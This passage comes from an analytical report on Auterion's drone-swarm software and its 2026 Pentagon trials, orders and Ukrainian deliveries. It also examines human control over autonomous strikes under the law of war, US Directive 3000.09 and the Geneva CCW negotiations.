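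Meier was careful about this in January, when, Biggs reports, he called Ukraine the proving ground for the company's "baseline systems". He was less clear a month later, when he told McElroy (2026), in *Ukraine’s drone war ignites European production drive*, that the technology was "not aspirational" and that Auterion develops its systems "by first proving them in combat". McElroy wrote that the swarm element was already undergoing battle tests across Ukraine. But Meier's example was terminal guidance on a single drone, in which a human operator picks a target and the drone still hits it after a jammer cuts the video. He also said the system was appearing at the front but was still new.

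Some Ukrainian units were flying swarms by then, but with Swarmer's software. In April, Auterion's own swarming was still only planned for Ukraine.

### How much time a swarm saves

Meier's boldest claim about Florida concerns "collapsing the kill chain", which means that an attack takes less time from decision to impact than the enemy needs to respond. The brochure for Auterion's SLM-10 design lists a range of 25 kilometres and an endurance of 20 minutes, which allows a rough check. A drone that covers the whole range in that time averages 75 kilometres an hour and needs 8 minutes to reach a target 10 kilometres away.

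Suppose a unit has found three armoured vehicles at that distance and an officer has already approved all three as targets. A single pilot who launches each drone as soon as the previous one has hit takes 24 minutes to hit all three, while an operator with a swarm takes 8 minutes.

| Method | People flying | First hit | Second hit | Third hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pilot, drones in turn | 1 | 8 min | 16 min | 24 min |
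| Three pilots at once | 3 | 8 min | 8 min | 8 min |
| One operator with a swarm | 1 | 8 min | 8 min | 8 min |

The swarm hits the third vehicle 16 minutes sooner than a unit with one pilot, but a unit with three pilots and three free radio frequencies is just as fast. The first hit comes no sooner, because the drone still has to fly 10 kilometres. If "decision-to-impact" means the time from deciding to attack a vehicle to hitting it, the software has not shortened it for the first target.

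A swarm may even take longer to make its first hit. The table assumes that the officer has already checked the targets. If each check takes three minutes, the single pilot can launch after the first one and hit a vehicle 11 minutes after the officer starts. A swarm striking all three vehicles together has to wait nine minutes for the last approval, so its first hit comes after 17 minutes. Its last hit still comes much earlier than the single pilot's, which would take 27 minutes. The unit could save time by launching the swarm while the officer is still checking targets, but then somebody has to be sure they can hold back a drone whose target fails the check.

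Auterion's software therefore shortens the engage step for a force with few pilots. It can also shorten tracking, since nobody has to keep the third vehicle in view for 24 minutes while the pilot attacks the other two. Finding, fixing and approving the targets take as long as before. Assessment might become harder, because three vehicles need checking at once and the strike destroys the drones that had the best view of them.

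In its Florida release, Auterion claims only to have proved the "lethal finish". For the earlier steps, it points to the demonstration near Munich, where it says the swarm carried out "the full find, fix, and finish sequence", though it gave no timings for that event either. Using fixed-wing drones to search for targets while attack drones wait nearby could save significant time, because the attack drones would already be close when someone approved the strike. Nothing in the accounts of Camp Blanding suggests the drones there had to search for anything.

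The second half of Meier's claim, about the enemy's reaction, is more convincing. When a single pilot hits the first vehicle, the crews of the other two know they are under attack. The second crew has 8 minutes to respond and the third has 16. At 30 kilometres an hour, they could drive 4 and 8 kilometres, or they could find cover and switch on a jammer. If all three hits come within seconds, the other crews have no time to respond. Army Recognition makes much the same point when it contrasts a simultaneous attack with hitting targets one after another. Three well-coordinated pilots could also achieve this surprise, though they would struggle to match a computer's timing.

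To land the first hit sooner, an army has to launch from closer or fly faster. Meier seems to agree, telling McElroy in February that troops under fire should not have to wait 10 or 20 minutes for help and that drones should arrive in five. At 75 kilometres an hour, a drone covers just over six kilometres in five minutes, so the launcher would have to be that close to the fight. A drone launched from 10 kilometres away would have to fly at 120 kilometres an hour. Coordination between drones does not shorten the distance or increase their speed.

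The remaining benefit is that missions need fewer people, and there is some evidence for this from combat. The Ukrainian officer who used Swarmer's software said that a mission took three people (a planner, a drone operator and a navigator) instead of nine. That is a large reduction for an army short of soldiers. But the "one soldier" in Meier's slogan counts only the person who commands the drones. Other people have to find the targets, prepare the aircraft and arm the warheads, and at Camp Blanding several military specialists were there to help with three drones.

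### What Meier expected next

Meier told Biggs in January that the next step was "way higher numbers" of drones in a single attack. He said Auterion was building a command system that would let a commander use launchers placed in advance to "mass fire". "That coordination piece right now does not exist," he acknowledged, in the same week that his company announced that one-pilot, one-drone flying was "obsolete". He told Rozouvan that Nemyx's design could already support hundreds of drones, but gave no date for flying that many.

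In February Meier was more specific. According to McElroy, he estimated that widespread use could come as early as late 2027, and that within 18 months the best defence against a drone swarm would be another swarm. He imagined batteries of drones that would stand in one place for months or years, like air defence missiles today, and could attack targets on the ground as well as in the air. Meier was selling the equipment for this future, and had signed a production deal that weekend with Airlogix, a Ukrainian drone maker.

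Ecelbarger, who had helped run the Florida test, was less sure how many drones one person should command. He told DefenseScoop that higher headquarters might one day deal with swarms of hundreds or more, but that the right ratio was "an open ended question" that troops would have to settle by experiment. When the Pentagon invited companies to its next swarm trials that spring, it required at least four drones in the air at once, the number DefenseScoop had counted at Camp Blanding.

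## February to December 2026: orders, factories and rival swarms

After the Florida test, Meier told an interviewer that "the customer trusts the system enough to put live warheads on swarming drones". The customer was the Pentagon, which ordered about 30,000 small attack drones over the following months, some of them from Auterion. It then planned to buy 60,000 more from other companies, but it has not announced an order for Nemyx. Auterion's largest deals of the year, apparently paid for with German money, were to supply Ukraine with drones that attack one at a time.

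### What the Pentagon wanted from a swarm

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office invited companies to join Swarm Forge in the spring, with proposals due on April 17. Officials admitted in the invitation that the United States lacked "the inventory and the doctrine" to use cheap robotic weapons in large, coordinated groups, DefenseScoop reported.

Doctrine is an armed force's agreed way of fighting. Swarm doctrine would have to specify, for example, which unit launches the drones, who keeps friendly helicopters out of their way, and how many to send against a tank platoon. The office did not explain how Swarm Forge would produce this doctrine, but it asked companies for "validated swarm packages" that combine drones, software and tactics and are ready for combat units within 90 days. It therefore seems to have expected the sellers to work out some of the tactics.

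The table sets the main requirements beside the public accounts of the Florida test.

| Pentagon requirement | Florida test, January 2026 |
|---|---|
| At least four drones flying at once | Three or four, depending on the account |
| Drones and autonomy from several vendors | Apparently one company's software; drone makers unclear |
| Find, fix and finish a target autonomously | Finish only, after an operator assigned the targets |
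| Recognise several classes of target | Not reported |
| Navigate and communicate despite jamming | Not reported |
| Keep working after losing any one drone | Not reported; one drone led the others |

The Pentagon was asking for a much harder test than Auterion's January demonstration, which the company had called a breakthrough. Auterion may well have been able to do more than it showed.

The second requirement could be awkward for Auterion. Officials wrote that a mixed swarm meant "multi-vendor UAS command, control and autonomy" (UAS are unmanned aircraft systems), not just different aircraft from one seller. Near Munich, Auterion had flown drones from three manufacturers, but all of them ran Auterion's operating system. Nemyx is a good fit if the Pentagon only wants different makers' aircraft to fly together. But the Pentagon may also want different makers' autonomy software to work together,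 which Auterion has yet to demonstrate in public.

The office also wanted software that could change, during a mission, how certain it must be before it classifies an object as a target. That capability goes well beyond the tracking Auterion sold in 2024.

### Crucible 2

The office scheduled a trial called Crucible 2 for June 22 to 26 at Camp Blanding, where Auterion had flown in January. *DOW CDAO Selects 25 Companies for Crucible 2 Swarm Forge Initiative* (Jamison, 2026) reports that the office chose 25 companies from 133 proposals. They included Auterion Government Solutions, Anduril, Shield AI, Helsing, Lockheed Martin and Palantir. Swarmer, whose software Ukrainian units had already used in combat, was not on the list.

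It is unclear whether Auterion flew. The office said each company would either give a demonstration or watch, but did not say which companies would do which. It also planned to give all the selected companies contracts to continue their Swarm Forge work, so a contract from this round would not show that Auterion had outperformed the others.

Neither the Pentagon nor Auterion seems to have published any results or awards since then. Auterion announced the January test within 11 days, so its silence about June may mean it had nothing comparable to report. But the Pentagon may have restricted what companies could disclose, and none of the other 24 companies seems to have announced a victory either.

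A second, similar Pentagon competition offered $100 million in prizes for software that turns a commander's spoken, typed or touch-screen instructions into orders for many unmanned vehicles. Three Pentagon organisations launched it in January, according to the Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026). On November 20, Sputnik's *Pentagon Announces Development of Software to Control Drone Swarms* (2026) quoted a Pentagon statement that the programme had "advanced", and added that results would follow when it ended. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet and a poor source on the US military, but it had little reason to invent such a routine statement. If the report is accurate, the Pentagon was still developing, ten months after the Florida test, software for one operator to command a mixed fleet.

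### Auterion in the Drone Dominance contests

The Pentagon spent its money on small attack drones mainly through another programme, Drone Dominance, which has a budget of $1.1 billion to buy more than 200,000 by about 2027. Companies compete in rounds called Gauntlets, and the highest scorers receive orders.

The first Gauntlet began in February at Fort Benning, Georgia, with 26 manufacturers. About 100 people, mostly soldiers, marines and special operations troops, flew the drones after two hours of training. According to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Drone Dominance Gauntlet Names 11 FPV Winners*, they had to find and attack a stationary target up to 10 kilometres away, first with one drone and then with several in the air. They also flew shorter missions among buildings. Each company's final score combined mission performance, the troops' opinions and an assessment of whether the company could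 produce drones in quantity.

Auterion was one of 11 companies that won orders. It scored between 77 and 80.3 points, well behind the winner's 99.3, and probably came fifth, judging by its place in the list of finalists in DefenseScoop's *British company tops leaderboard for Pentagon's Drone Dominance Program* (2026). The winner could receive an order for up to 2,500 drones and the eleventh company one for 1,500, so Auterion's order was presumably between the two. At the maximum price of $5,000 per drone, it would be worth between $7.5 million and $12.5 million.

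For a buyer, this result is more useful than anything in Auterion's press releases, because ordinary troops flew the company's drone and the Pentagon scored it in a contest with 25 competitors. Auterion had claimed that soldiers in Hawaii could fly its swarms after two hours of training, and a respectable score from troops with the same amount of training makes its drones' ease of use more believable. However, the score covers a complete drone and a factory, so a buyer can't tell from it how much the guidance software contributed. Pentagon officials also warned that the ranking was "not a statement about the best drones in the industry".

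The winning drone, made by Britain's Skycutter with the Ukrainian company SkyFall, was a fibre-optic version of the Shrike with 20 kilometres of cable. The organisers did not test resistance to jamming, the cable's best-known advantage, in this round. The Shrike may have benefited instead from a steady picture at long range, since it came first in the long-distance missions. The Defense Innovation Unit, which runs the programme, later said that only 24 percent of the drones in that round reached 10 kilometres.

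The contest also did not test the main advantages of Auterion's guidance, because there was no jamming and the long-distance target did not move. Troops flew several drones at the same time, but the organisers did not plan to test whether a single operator could control them until the third and fourth rounds.

The second Gauntlet took place in late summer at Fort Carson, Colorado. A qualifying event in Michigan had started with 49 companies and 79 types of drone, according to Eurasia Review's *U.S. Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway*. At Fort Carson, 19 companies flew 23 types on 1,858 sorties. Auterion entered the "deep strike" category but did not make the leaderboard, according to *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026). The category had 11 entrants and five leaderboard places, so Auterion finished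 between sixth and eleventh. The Pentagon plans to buy about 60,000 drones from the companies on the leaderboards.

That is a clear setback for Auterion, but many other companies also had setbacks. Of the 11 companies that won orders in the first round, only Skycutter, Neros and ModalAI made a leaderboard in the second, and several of the rest do not appear among the entrants. Range probably did not decide the result in Auterion's category, since all 11 drones in it reached 15 kilometres.

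It isn't publicly known whether the companies faced jamming at Fort Carson, an important question for Auterion, which sells its drones on their resistance to it. Plans from the spring included "comprehensive C-UAS", meaning measures against drones, which can include jamming, and at least one night mission. Harper's report mentions neither, and officials said only that this was the programme's "most demanding test to date". The result is bad news for Auterion if there was heavy jamming, but if there was none, the second contest revealed no more about its drones' resistance than the first.

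### 50,000 Shrikes

Between the two Gauntlets, Auterion partnered with SkyFall, whose fibre-optic Shrike had beaten it in the first. On July 13 the companies announced that they had begun delivering 50,000 Shrikes with Auterion's strike kit to Ukraine. These Shrikes use radio control and terminal guidance instead of a fibre-optic cable, so the airframe is now available with either of the two main defences against jamming.

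Auterion described the funder only as "a European NATO nation". In *Skyfall and Auterion delivering Shrike UAVs with Skynode S autonomy to Ukraine*, Rozouvan (2026) cites a defence source who said the funder was Germany, and adds that the companies combine the kit with the drone in Germany. At the reported price of about $2,050 per drone, the order is worth a little over $100 million.

Most of that money pays for things other than the airframe. Inside Unmanned Systems reported that the cheapest daytime Shrike costs as little as $300 to produce, and a fibre-optic version for night operations around $1,500. These are production costs, whereas the $2,050 also covers ground stations and overheads, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, Auterion's guidance seems to be no cheaper than a fibre-optic cable, at least before the full effect of the rise in fibre prices.

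Deliveries seem to have been quick. By November 20, Meier was saying that the two companies had supplied more than 50,000 drones with terminal guidance, according to CPM Defence Network's *Auterion und Skyfall gründen Joint Venture* (2026), a German-language reprint of Auterion's release. If all of these were part of the July order, the companies delivered roughly 2,700 a week for more than four months. Neither the German nor the Ukrainian government seems to have confirmed the number.

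InternetUA's *У Німеччині запустять виробництво українських FPV-дронів Shrike для Сил оборони* (2026) reports the 50,000 deliveries, but also says that SkyFall sees room to develop the Shrike through swarm technology and the "gradual introduction" of machine vision. This fits poorly with Meier's statement, because a drone with Auterion's kit already has machine vision. SkyFall was most likely describing its whole range, most of which doesn't have the kit.

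These drones, added to the roughly 40,000 kits that Auterion had counted by July, bring the total to about 90,000. That is a large number for a guided weapon, but only about 1 percent of the FPV drones that Ukrainian industry can make in a year. Auterion has published no hit rate for the new drones, so the public has learned little from the second large delivery, as from the first, about how well the kit performs.

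### Long-range drones from a factory near Munich

Auterion's other Ukrainian partner, Airlogix, makes much larger and more expensive aircraft. The two companies set up a joint venture in February. In April, Rozouvan reported that they planned to build several thousand drones a year near Munich, all for Ukraine, and later open a second factory in eastern Germany.

Production started in early September. The companies said they had built the first drones and would complete a German government order for more than 5,000 by mid-2027, according to dpa-AFX's *Deutsche Serienproduktion von Drohnen für Kiew geht los* (2026). That is about 500 a month, consistent with the April plan. One model has a medium range and the other can fly up to 1,500 kilometres. Meduza's *Germany begins mass production of attack drones for Ukraine* (2026) says the partners had not disclosed the models' names, but Großwald's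 *Auterion Airlogix Starts Series Production of Seth-X and Anubis Strike Drones* (2026) gives them in its title.

Unnamed people in the industry, not the German government, put the value of the order at about €300 million. That averages around €60,000 per drone, the cost of about 30 Shrikes with guidance kits. To justify that price, a drone has to attack targets the Shrike can't reach, such as fuel depots or air bases far behind the front.

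Auterion's experience with FPV drones is only partly relevant to such flights. Terminal guidance steers a drone over the last stretch, but a drone travelling 1,500 kilometres must first navigate over territory where jamming may block satellite navigation for hours, which requires camera navigation or something similar. A summary above the dpa-AFX article says AI makes the drones immune to jamming, much as Auterion once claimed for Skynode S. The article itself says only that the AI is meant to keep electronic countermeasures from disrupting the drone.

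Meier promised deliveries before the end of 2026. There is no public confirmation yet that any of these drones have reached Ukraine. The April plan also included swarming, but the September report from dpa-AFX doesn't mention it.

### The SkyFall factory agreement

On November 20, Auterion and SkyFall signed an agreement in Berlin to make drones together in Germany, with Chancellor Friedrich Merz and Ukraine's prime minister, Serhii Koretskyi, looking on. CPM Defence Network's headline says the companies are founding a joint venture, but the text says they "intend" to found one. They have not disclosed where the factory will be, when it will open or how many drones it will make. They plan to start with the Shrike and later add longer-range attack drones and interceptors, which destroy other drones.

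The interceptors fit a shift Meier had described in July. He told Biggs (2026), in *Auterion’s CEO on drone warfare, interceptors, and the operating system for autonomy*, that the company was adapting its attack software to stop incoming drones and, eventually, whole swarms.

Germany's contribution is the least certain part of the deal. An industry source told Reuters that the government would help pay for the factory and commit to ordering drones for Ukraine, with support in the hundreds of millions of euros. EconoTimes' *SkyFall, Auterion Plan German Drone Factory To Supply Ukraine* (2026) relayed this account and noted that neither the companies nor the government had published an official figure. Four days later, Euronews' *Deutschland produziert künftig ukrainische Kampfdrohnen* (2026) also reported support on that scale. Even €100 million, the lowest amount that fits the description,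 would roughly match the July order.

The German armed forces have not ordered any of these drones. In the April announcement, Auterion ruled out German purchases of the Airlogix models for the time being, and in November the partners called sales of the Shrike to Germany a long-term option. The table shows how firm each of the year's deals was by early December.

| Deal | Drones | Value | Source of the value | Stage |
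|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, first Gauntlet | 1,500 to 2,500 (estimate) | Up to $12.5 million | Calculated from contest rules | Order won in March |
| Shrikes with strike kits | 50,000 | About $100 million | Calculated from a press report | Delivered, according to Auterion |
| Airlogix long-range drones | More than 5,000 | About €300 million | Industry sources | In production, due by mid-2027 |
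| SkyFall factory | Not disclosed | Hundreds of millions of euros | Industry source | Agreement to form a venture |

Almost all this business is for Ukraine and, if the sources are right, almost all the money is German. Auterion's sales therefore depend heavily on the German government's continued support for Ukraine's war effort. The company told dpa-AFX that it was profitable and had about 300 employees, but would not disclose its revenue.

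### Two forecasts about Nemyx

In January, after interviewing Meier, Hambling thought Ukraine might be using Nemyx within a few months. In September 2025, Auterion was already planning to upload Nemyx to the strike kits it was due to deliver by the end of that year, according to News Sniffer's *US to supply Ukraine with advanced drone swarm technology*, which cites the Financial Times.

Judging by public statements, the forecast has not come true. In July, Auterion said the Shrikes would get swarming "through a future software update", and Meier offered customers "terminal guidance today and a path to swarming tomorrow". In August, Manson reported that Auterion's drones in Ukraine were attacking one at a time. CPM Defence Network's version of the November release about SkyFall mentions terminal guidance and target acquisition but not swarming.

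The battle tests that McElroy mentioned in February may have been small trials. But Auterion advertises its technology heavily, so it would probably not have called swarming a future update in July if Ukrainian units had been using it regularly.

Auterion has not explained the delay. It says the Shrike needs no new hardware for swarming, so the cause must be something else. The software may not yet cope with jamming at the front, or Ukrainian commanders may not want it. Crews would also have to prepare several drones at once. At the fault rate on Jajcay's team, they would need to prepare five or six to launch four together, and might lose all of them if Russian artillery found the launch site.

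Meier himself made the second forecast, saying in the interview that MEXC reposted that the United States "may" deploy Nemyx as soon as the end of 2026. With a few weeks left in the year, there is no public sign of a deployment. The Pentagon's orders from the first Gauntlet are for individual attack drones, and Auterion did not win an order in the second. Swarm Forge was the obvious route to deployment, since the Pentagon wanted packages from it to be ready for combat units within 90 days. Ninety days after Crucible 2 was September 24, and no announcement followed.

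Both of Meier's forecasts were too optimistic, though not strictly wrong, because he said "may". That is a reason for caution about his later ones. His February prediction about using swarms to stop other swarms runs until August 2027.

### How long the lead lasted

Auterion's narrower claim to be first may have been true on January 8. But STM announced its larger live-warhead strike on January 27, so any lead Auterion had in this category lasted at most 19 days.

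Swarm Aero (2026), an American competitor, says that one operator used its software to direct several aircraft and vessels in live-fire missions during a US Navy exercise at Key West, Florida, in April. The claim comes from the company's own press release, as Auterion's did in January. Swarm Aero's software had to coordinate very different vehicles, while Auterion's had to bring several small drones onto their targets at almost the same moment, and neither company has shown that it can do both.

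Shield AI may have moved further ahead commercially. In 2026 it won a Pentagon contract to put its Hivemind software on LUCAS, a cheap one-way attack drone made by another American company, SpektreWorks. The aim is for one operator to manage a swarm of them, according to *DoD Grants Shield AI Contract for LUCAS Drone Autonomous Software Integration* by SamSearch, a website that collects information on government contracts. SamSearch describes the work as part of a pilot programme, so the contract doesn't prove that a swarm is ready for combat. Still, Auterion has announced no equivalent Pentagon contract for Nemyx.

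Swarmer also still had combat experience, which none of these demonstrations can match. Auterion's advantage is the number of its computers already in use. If the swarm update works, it could in principle let tens of thousands of existing Shrikes join swarms. Competitors would struggle to copy that quickly, though many of the drones will be gone before the update arrives.

The public may get a better comparison in 2027. The Pentagon plans to start the third Gauntlet about six months after the second. Its planning documents for the final two rounds list moving targets, disrupted communications and navigation, and one operator controlling several drones at once.

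## Who decides to strike: human control and the law up to December 2026

According to Auterion, the operator in the Florida test assigned the targets and authorised the strikes, and software flew the drones. Meier also says the operator can arm or disarm the whole group at will. In *Pentagon’s Mass-Drone Test Signals Near-Term Deployment*, Hambling described the operator as a "mission commander" overseeing the swarm, and concluded that commanders need not fear "unleashing an unpredictable weapon".

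That is fair as long as nothing changes between the operator's click and the impact. But a jammer may cut the link, a civilian may walk into the target area, or a drone may crash and another drone may take over its target. The operator may also have had too many targets to check properly before clicking.

### What the law of war requires

The main rules are in the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. Ukraine, Russia and Germany have joined it. The United States has not, but it accepts that its forces must follow the three duties that matter most here.

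*Distinction* means that attackers may aim only at fighters and military objects, so they may target a tank but not a farmer's tractor. They also may not target soldiers who surrender or are too badly wounded to fight.

*Proportionality* applies when an attack on a military target would also hurt civilians. The attack is illegal if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. The treaty gives no number for "excessive". Lawyers judge a commander by what it was reasonable to expect before the attack, not by how many people died.

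To take *precautions*, an attacker has to do everything feasible to check the target, choose weapons and timing that spare civilians, and call off the attack if the target turns out not to be military or the harm would be excessive.

All these duties fall on people. A drone cannot break the law, so the legal question is whether the people who planned and launched the attack knew enough about what the drone would do.

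### When something changes after the click

If an officer approves an attack on an armoured vehicle beside a farmhouse and a jammer then cuts the link to the drone, Meier says the drone will still try to hit its target. The law does not in itself forbid letting the drone continue, because nobody can recall an artillery shell either, and the duty to call off an attack binds only people who can still do so.

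The difference is how long the weapon flies after a person approves the strike. A shell is in the air for perhaps a minute. A drone flying at 75 kilometres an hour needs a similar time, about 48 seconds, if it takes over from its pilot one kilometre from the target. But if the operator of a swarm approves the targets at launch, from 10 kilometres away, the drones need about eight minutes, and a family can come home in that time. An officer who knows the link may fail therefore has to ask whether civilians could arrive during the flight, as well as whether any are there now. The answer is easy for a vehicle in an empty field. In a village street it may be impossible to know, and the officer should then wait until the drones are closer before approving the strike, or use a fibre-optic drone.

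Auterion could reduce the danger by making a drone abort after a set time or outside a set area. The company does not seem to have said publicly whether Nemyx has such a limit.

If the link holds and a civilian car stops beside the target, the attack does not automatically become illegal. The risk to the people in the car may not be excessive if the target is a rocket launcher about to fire on a city, but it probably is if the target is an empty supply truck. Tracking software can't make this comparison, because it only follows the object that somebody marked. A person has to notice the car, weigh the harm and act within seconds.

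Simultaneous strikes make this harder. When three drones arrive together, their operator has to watch three video feeds in the same few seconds, so the timing that surprises the enemy also leaves the least time for last checks. Meier, describing the safety system, mentions only disarming "the entire swarm". If the operator can't disarm a single drone, sparing one car means calling off all three attacks, which they may hesitate to do under pressure.

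A drone that takes over a lost drone's target is still attacking something the operator approved. But it may arrive minutes later, from another direction or with a different warhead, so the officer's estimate of the danger to the farmhouse may no longer hold. An approval that covers any drone in the group for a limited time would solve most of this problem.

A drone that hits its target stops sending its heartbeat, just as a lost drone does. If the software records the hit as a loss, it may send another drone to a burning vehicle with its wounded crew lying beside it. The law protects crew members who can no longer fight, and any medics who have come to help them. Auterion has not explained how Nemyx distinguishes a hit from a loss. The drone could send a last message just before impact, but that would confirm only that it got close to the target.

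Hambling expects that single operators will soon hit thirty or more targets at a time. Checking thirty targets at three minutes each takes an hour and a half, and many will have moved by then. At ten seconds each, the checks take five minutes, but ten seconds is not long to tell a gun carrier from a tractor. The law sets no minimum time for a check. It also lets a commander approve a group of targets together, so thirty tanks on an empty road need not take thirty separate decisions. Group approval would be harder to justify if two ambulances and a bus were among the tanks.

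If an operator misidentifies one target in a hundred, the chance of at least one mistake is 3 percent in an attack on three targets and 26 percent in an attack on thirty. Thirty pilots with the same error rate would make just as many mistakes, so size alone does not make a swarm more dangerous per target. The danger per target would increase if one operator had to hurry and made more errors as a result. If the error rate rose to 5 percent, the chance of at least one mistake across thirty targets would be 79 percent.

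### How many drones can one person supervise?

In the experiment closest to this situation, Cummings and Guerlain (2007), in *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles*, had 42 US Navy personnel each supervise 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight. The participants redirected missiles to urgent new targets while doing other tasks. With 16 missiles, they did significantly worse on three measures of performance and understood the situation less well.

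The researchers proposed that performance drops once an operator is busy more than about 70 percent of the time. By that rule, an operator can manage about four drones if each needs ten seconds of attention a minute, or 14 if each needs three. Software like Nemyx can reduce the attention that flying takes, but it does much less to shorten the time needed to examine a target.

A larger field trial had a more encouraging result. In November 2021, a single commander directed a swarm of more than 100 flying and ground robots at Fort Campbell, an Army base in Kentucky, as part of a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In *Can a Single Human Supervise a Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker estimated the commander's workload from body sensor data. The workload often crossed the threshold for overload, but only for a few minutes at a time, and the commander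 completed the missions.

The results are compatible because the tasks differed. The Fort Campbell commander gave orders to groups of unarmed robots searching a mock town, while the Navy personnel made decisions about individual missiles. Approving strikes is more like the Navy task. Neither experiment measured how often an operator notices a civilian in one of several video feeds. An army would need to know this before letting one person approve thirty strikes. Auterion has reported that soldiers could fly its swarms after two hours of training, which is evidence that the controls are easy to use but doesn't show how well the soldiers judge targets.

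### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon has had its own rules on autonomous weapons since 2012, in Directive 3000.09. The January 2023 version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve every strike. When the Pentagon released it, an official told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense.

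Most of the directive is about testing and design. The armed services must test a weapon under realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts. Operators need clear information about what the weapon is doing and clear ways to switch its functions on and off. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must break off the attack or request further instructions from the operator.

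That last rule applies to Meier's promise that a drone without communications will use its "best efforts". Under the directive, the drone may carry on if it can hit the approved target roughly when and where the commander expected. If it is late, or the target has driven into a town, it has to stop because it cannot contact an operator.

Autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt. They attack only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected, and they may use terminal guidance. Auterion's strike kit is in this category, and so is Nemyx as the company described it in Florida.

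But the exemption applies only if the weapon has no mode in which it is meant to choose its own targets. In August 2026, Meier told Bloomberg that the technology could already run the whole process without a human commander. If the Pentagon bought a version with such a mode, that version would have to go through the senior review, even if commanders promised never to switch the mode on. A software update that added such a mode to an existing weapon would also require the review, and Auterion plans to deliver swarming as an update.

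The directive does not cover munitions that an operator guides by hand, including through a wire. A fibre-optic drone therefore seems to need no review under it, although it is just as lethal as a drone with Auterion's kit.

The directive binds the Pentagon, not the Ukrainian army. It directly affects the 33,000 kits only through a clause that requires the usual security and disclosure checks for foreign transfers of such weapons. Ukrainian commanders decide how their crews use the kits.

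### The 2026 rewrite

The Pentagon did not revise the directive in 2025. On June 5, 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days, by September 3, and annual reviews after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the new version.

The memorandum could lead to looser or tighter rules. It calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI. It also requires military AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and its results and "take corrective action as needed". Nobody can monitor or correct a drone that has lost its link. Under another clause, no company may be able to disable or materially change an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval, so Auterion could not send software updates to American drones on its own.

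A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that a rushed rewrite could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He also worried that an adversary might trick a hastily fielded weapon into attacking the wrong people so that the host country would expel American forces. This is a realistic concern for a drone that steers by camera, since both armies in Ukraine already use decoys to fool cameras. Gallego asked whether the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group had any staff working on civilian harm, and wanted answers by June 26.

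Some senators want to define the directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", which has never had a clear definition, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The panel's proposal would require human supervision, a way to intervene or stop the attack, fail-safe manual control, and records of how the system selected its targets. Read strictly, this would rule out a drone that continues its attack after losing its link to the operator. The record-keeping would also take some engineering, because an attack drone destroys any data stored on board when it hits.

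In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that the Pentagon should extend its definition of an autonomous weapon to software that assigns targets to many drones, because that software can make the lethal decision even if each drone only follows orders. Whether Nemyx met this definition would depend on who ranks the targets and whether software can add any to the list. The change makes sense because otherwise a developer could move the choice of target from the drone to a computer on the ground and describe every drone as semi-autonomous.

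### "Minimal operator intervention"

In the Swarm Forge invitation in the spring of 2026, officials wanted "minimal operator intervention required for swarm control", but under "meaningful human command", DefenseScoop reported. Other governments and alliances have chosen different words. The British, NATO and 42-state entries in the table come from The Cove, an Australian Army website, and the Geneva draft comes from ThePrint.

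| Who | Wording |
|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | "appropriate levels of human judgment" |
| Swarm Forge | "meaningful human command" |
| British military | "appropriate human oversight" |
| NATO | "appropriate levels of judgment and care" |
| 42 states, September 2025 | "meaningful human control" |
| Draft in the Geneva talks, March 2026 | "context appropriate human judgment and control" |

The two Swarm Forge phrases don't have to conflict. An operator can leave the flying to software and still decide what to attack, as Auterion says happened in Florida. But "command" is a weaker word than "control", since a captain who orders a platoon to take a hill is in command without choosing each shot. The captain can leave those choices to the soldiers because they have legal duties of their own and can hold fire when they see a child. A drone has no such judgement, so a commander who gives it the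 same kind of order has to supply all of it in advance.

Swarm Forge also asked for drones that could carry out entire "find, fix, finish" missions autonomously. Combined with "minimal intervention", this would allow a system in which a person approves an area and a type of target and the software picks the individual vehicles. The invitation does not say whether that would count as meaningful command. In August 2025, a military official at a drone experiment in Indiana said autonomous targeting and firing was "not protocol right now", but "eventually we're going to have to get there", according to Defense One's *The Pentagon plan to Americanize drone warfare*.

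### The talks in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that restricts particular kinds of arms. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. The UN General Assembly, which does not require consensus, adopted a non-binding resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2024 by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against.

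In August 2026, the UN and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) jointly called on states to start treaty negotiations at the CCW's review conference in November. JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) reports that they wanted to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects the operator cannot predict and those that target people. The ICRC thought the draft report by the CCW's expert group was a sufficient basis for negotiations, but in September the group adopted a much weaker version.

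Russia blocked the agenda when the conference opened on November 16. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the main text changed over the week.

| Time | What the draft told states to do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" a "protocol" or "instrument or instruments" |
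| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", largely to "specify" and "codify" existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

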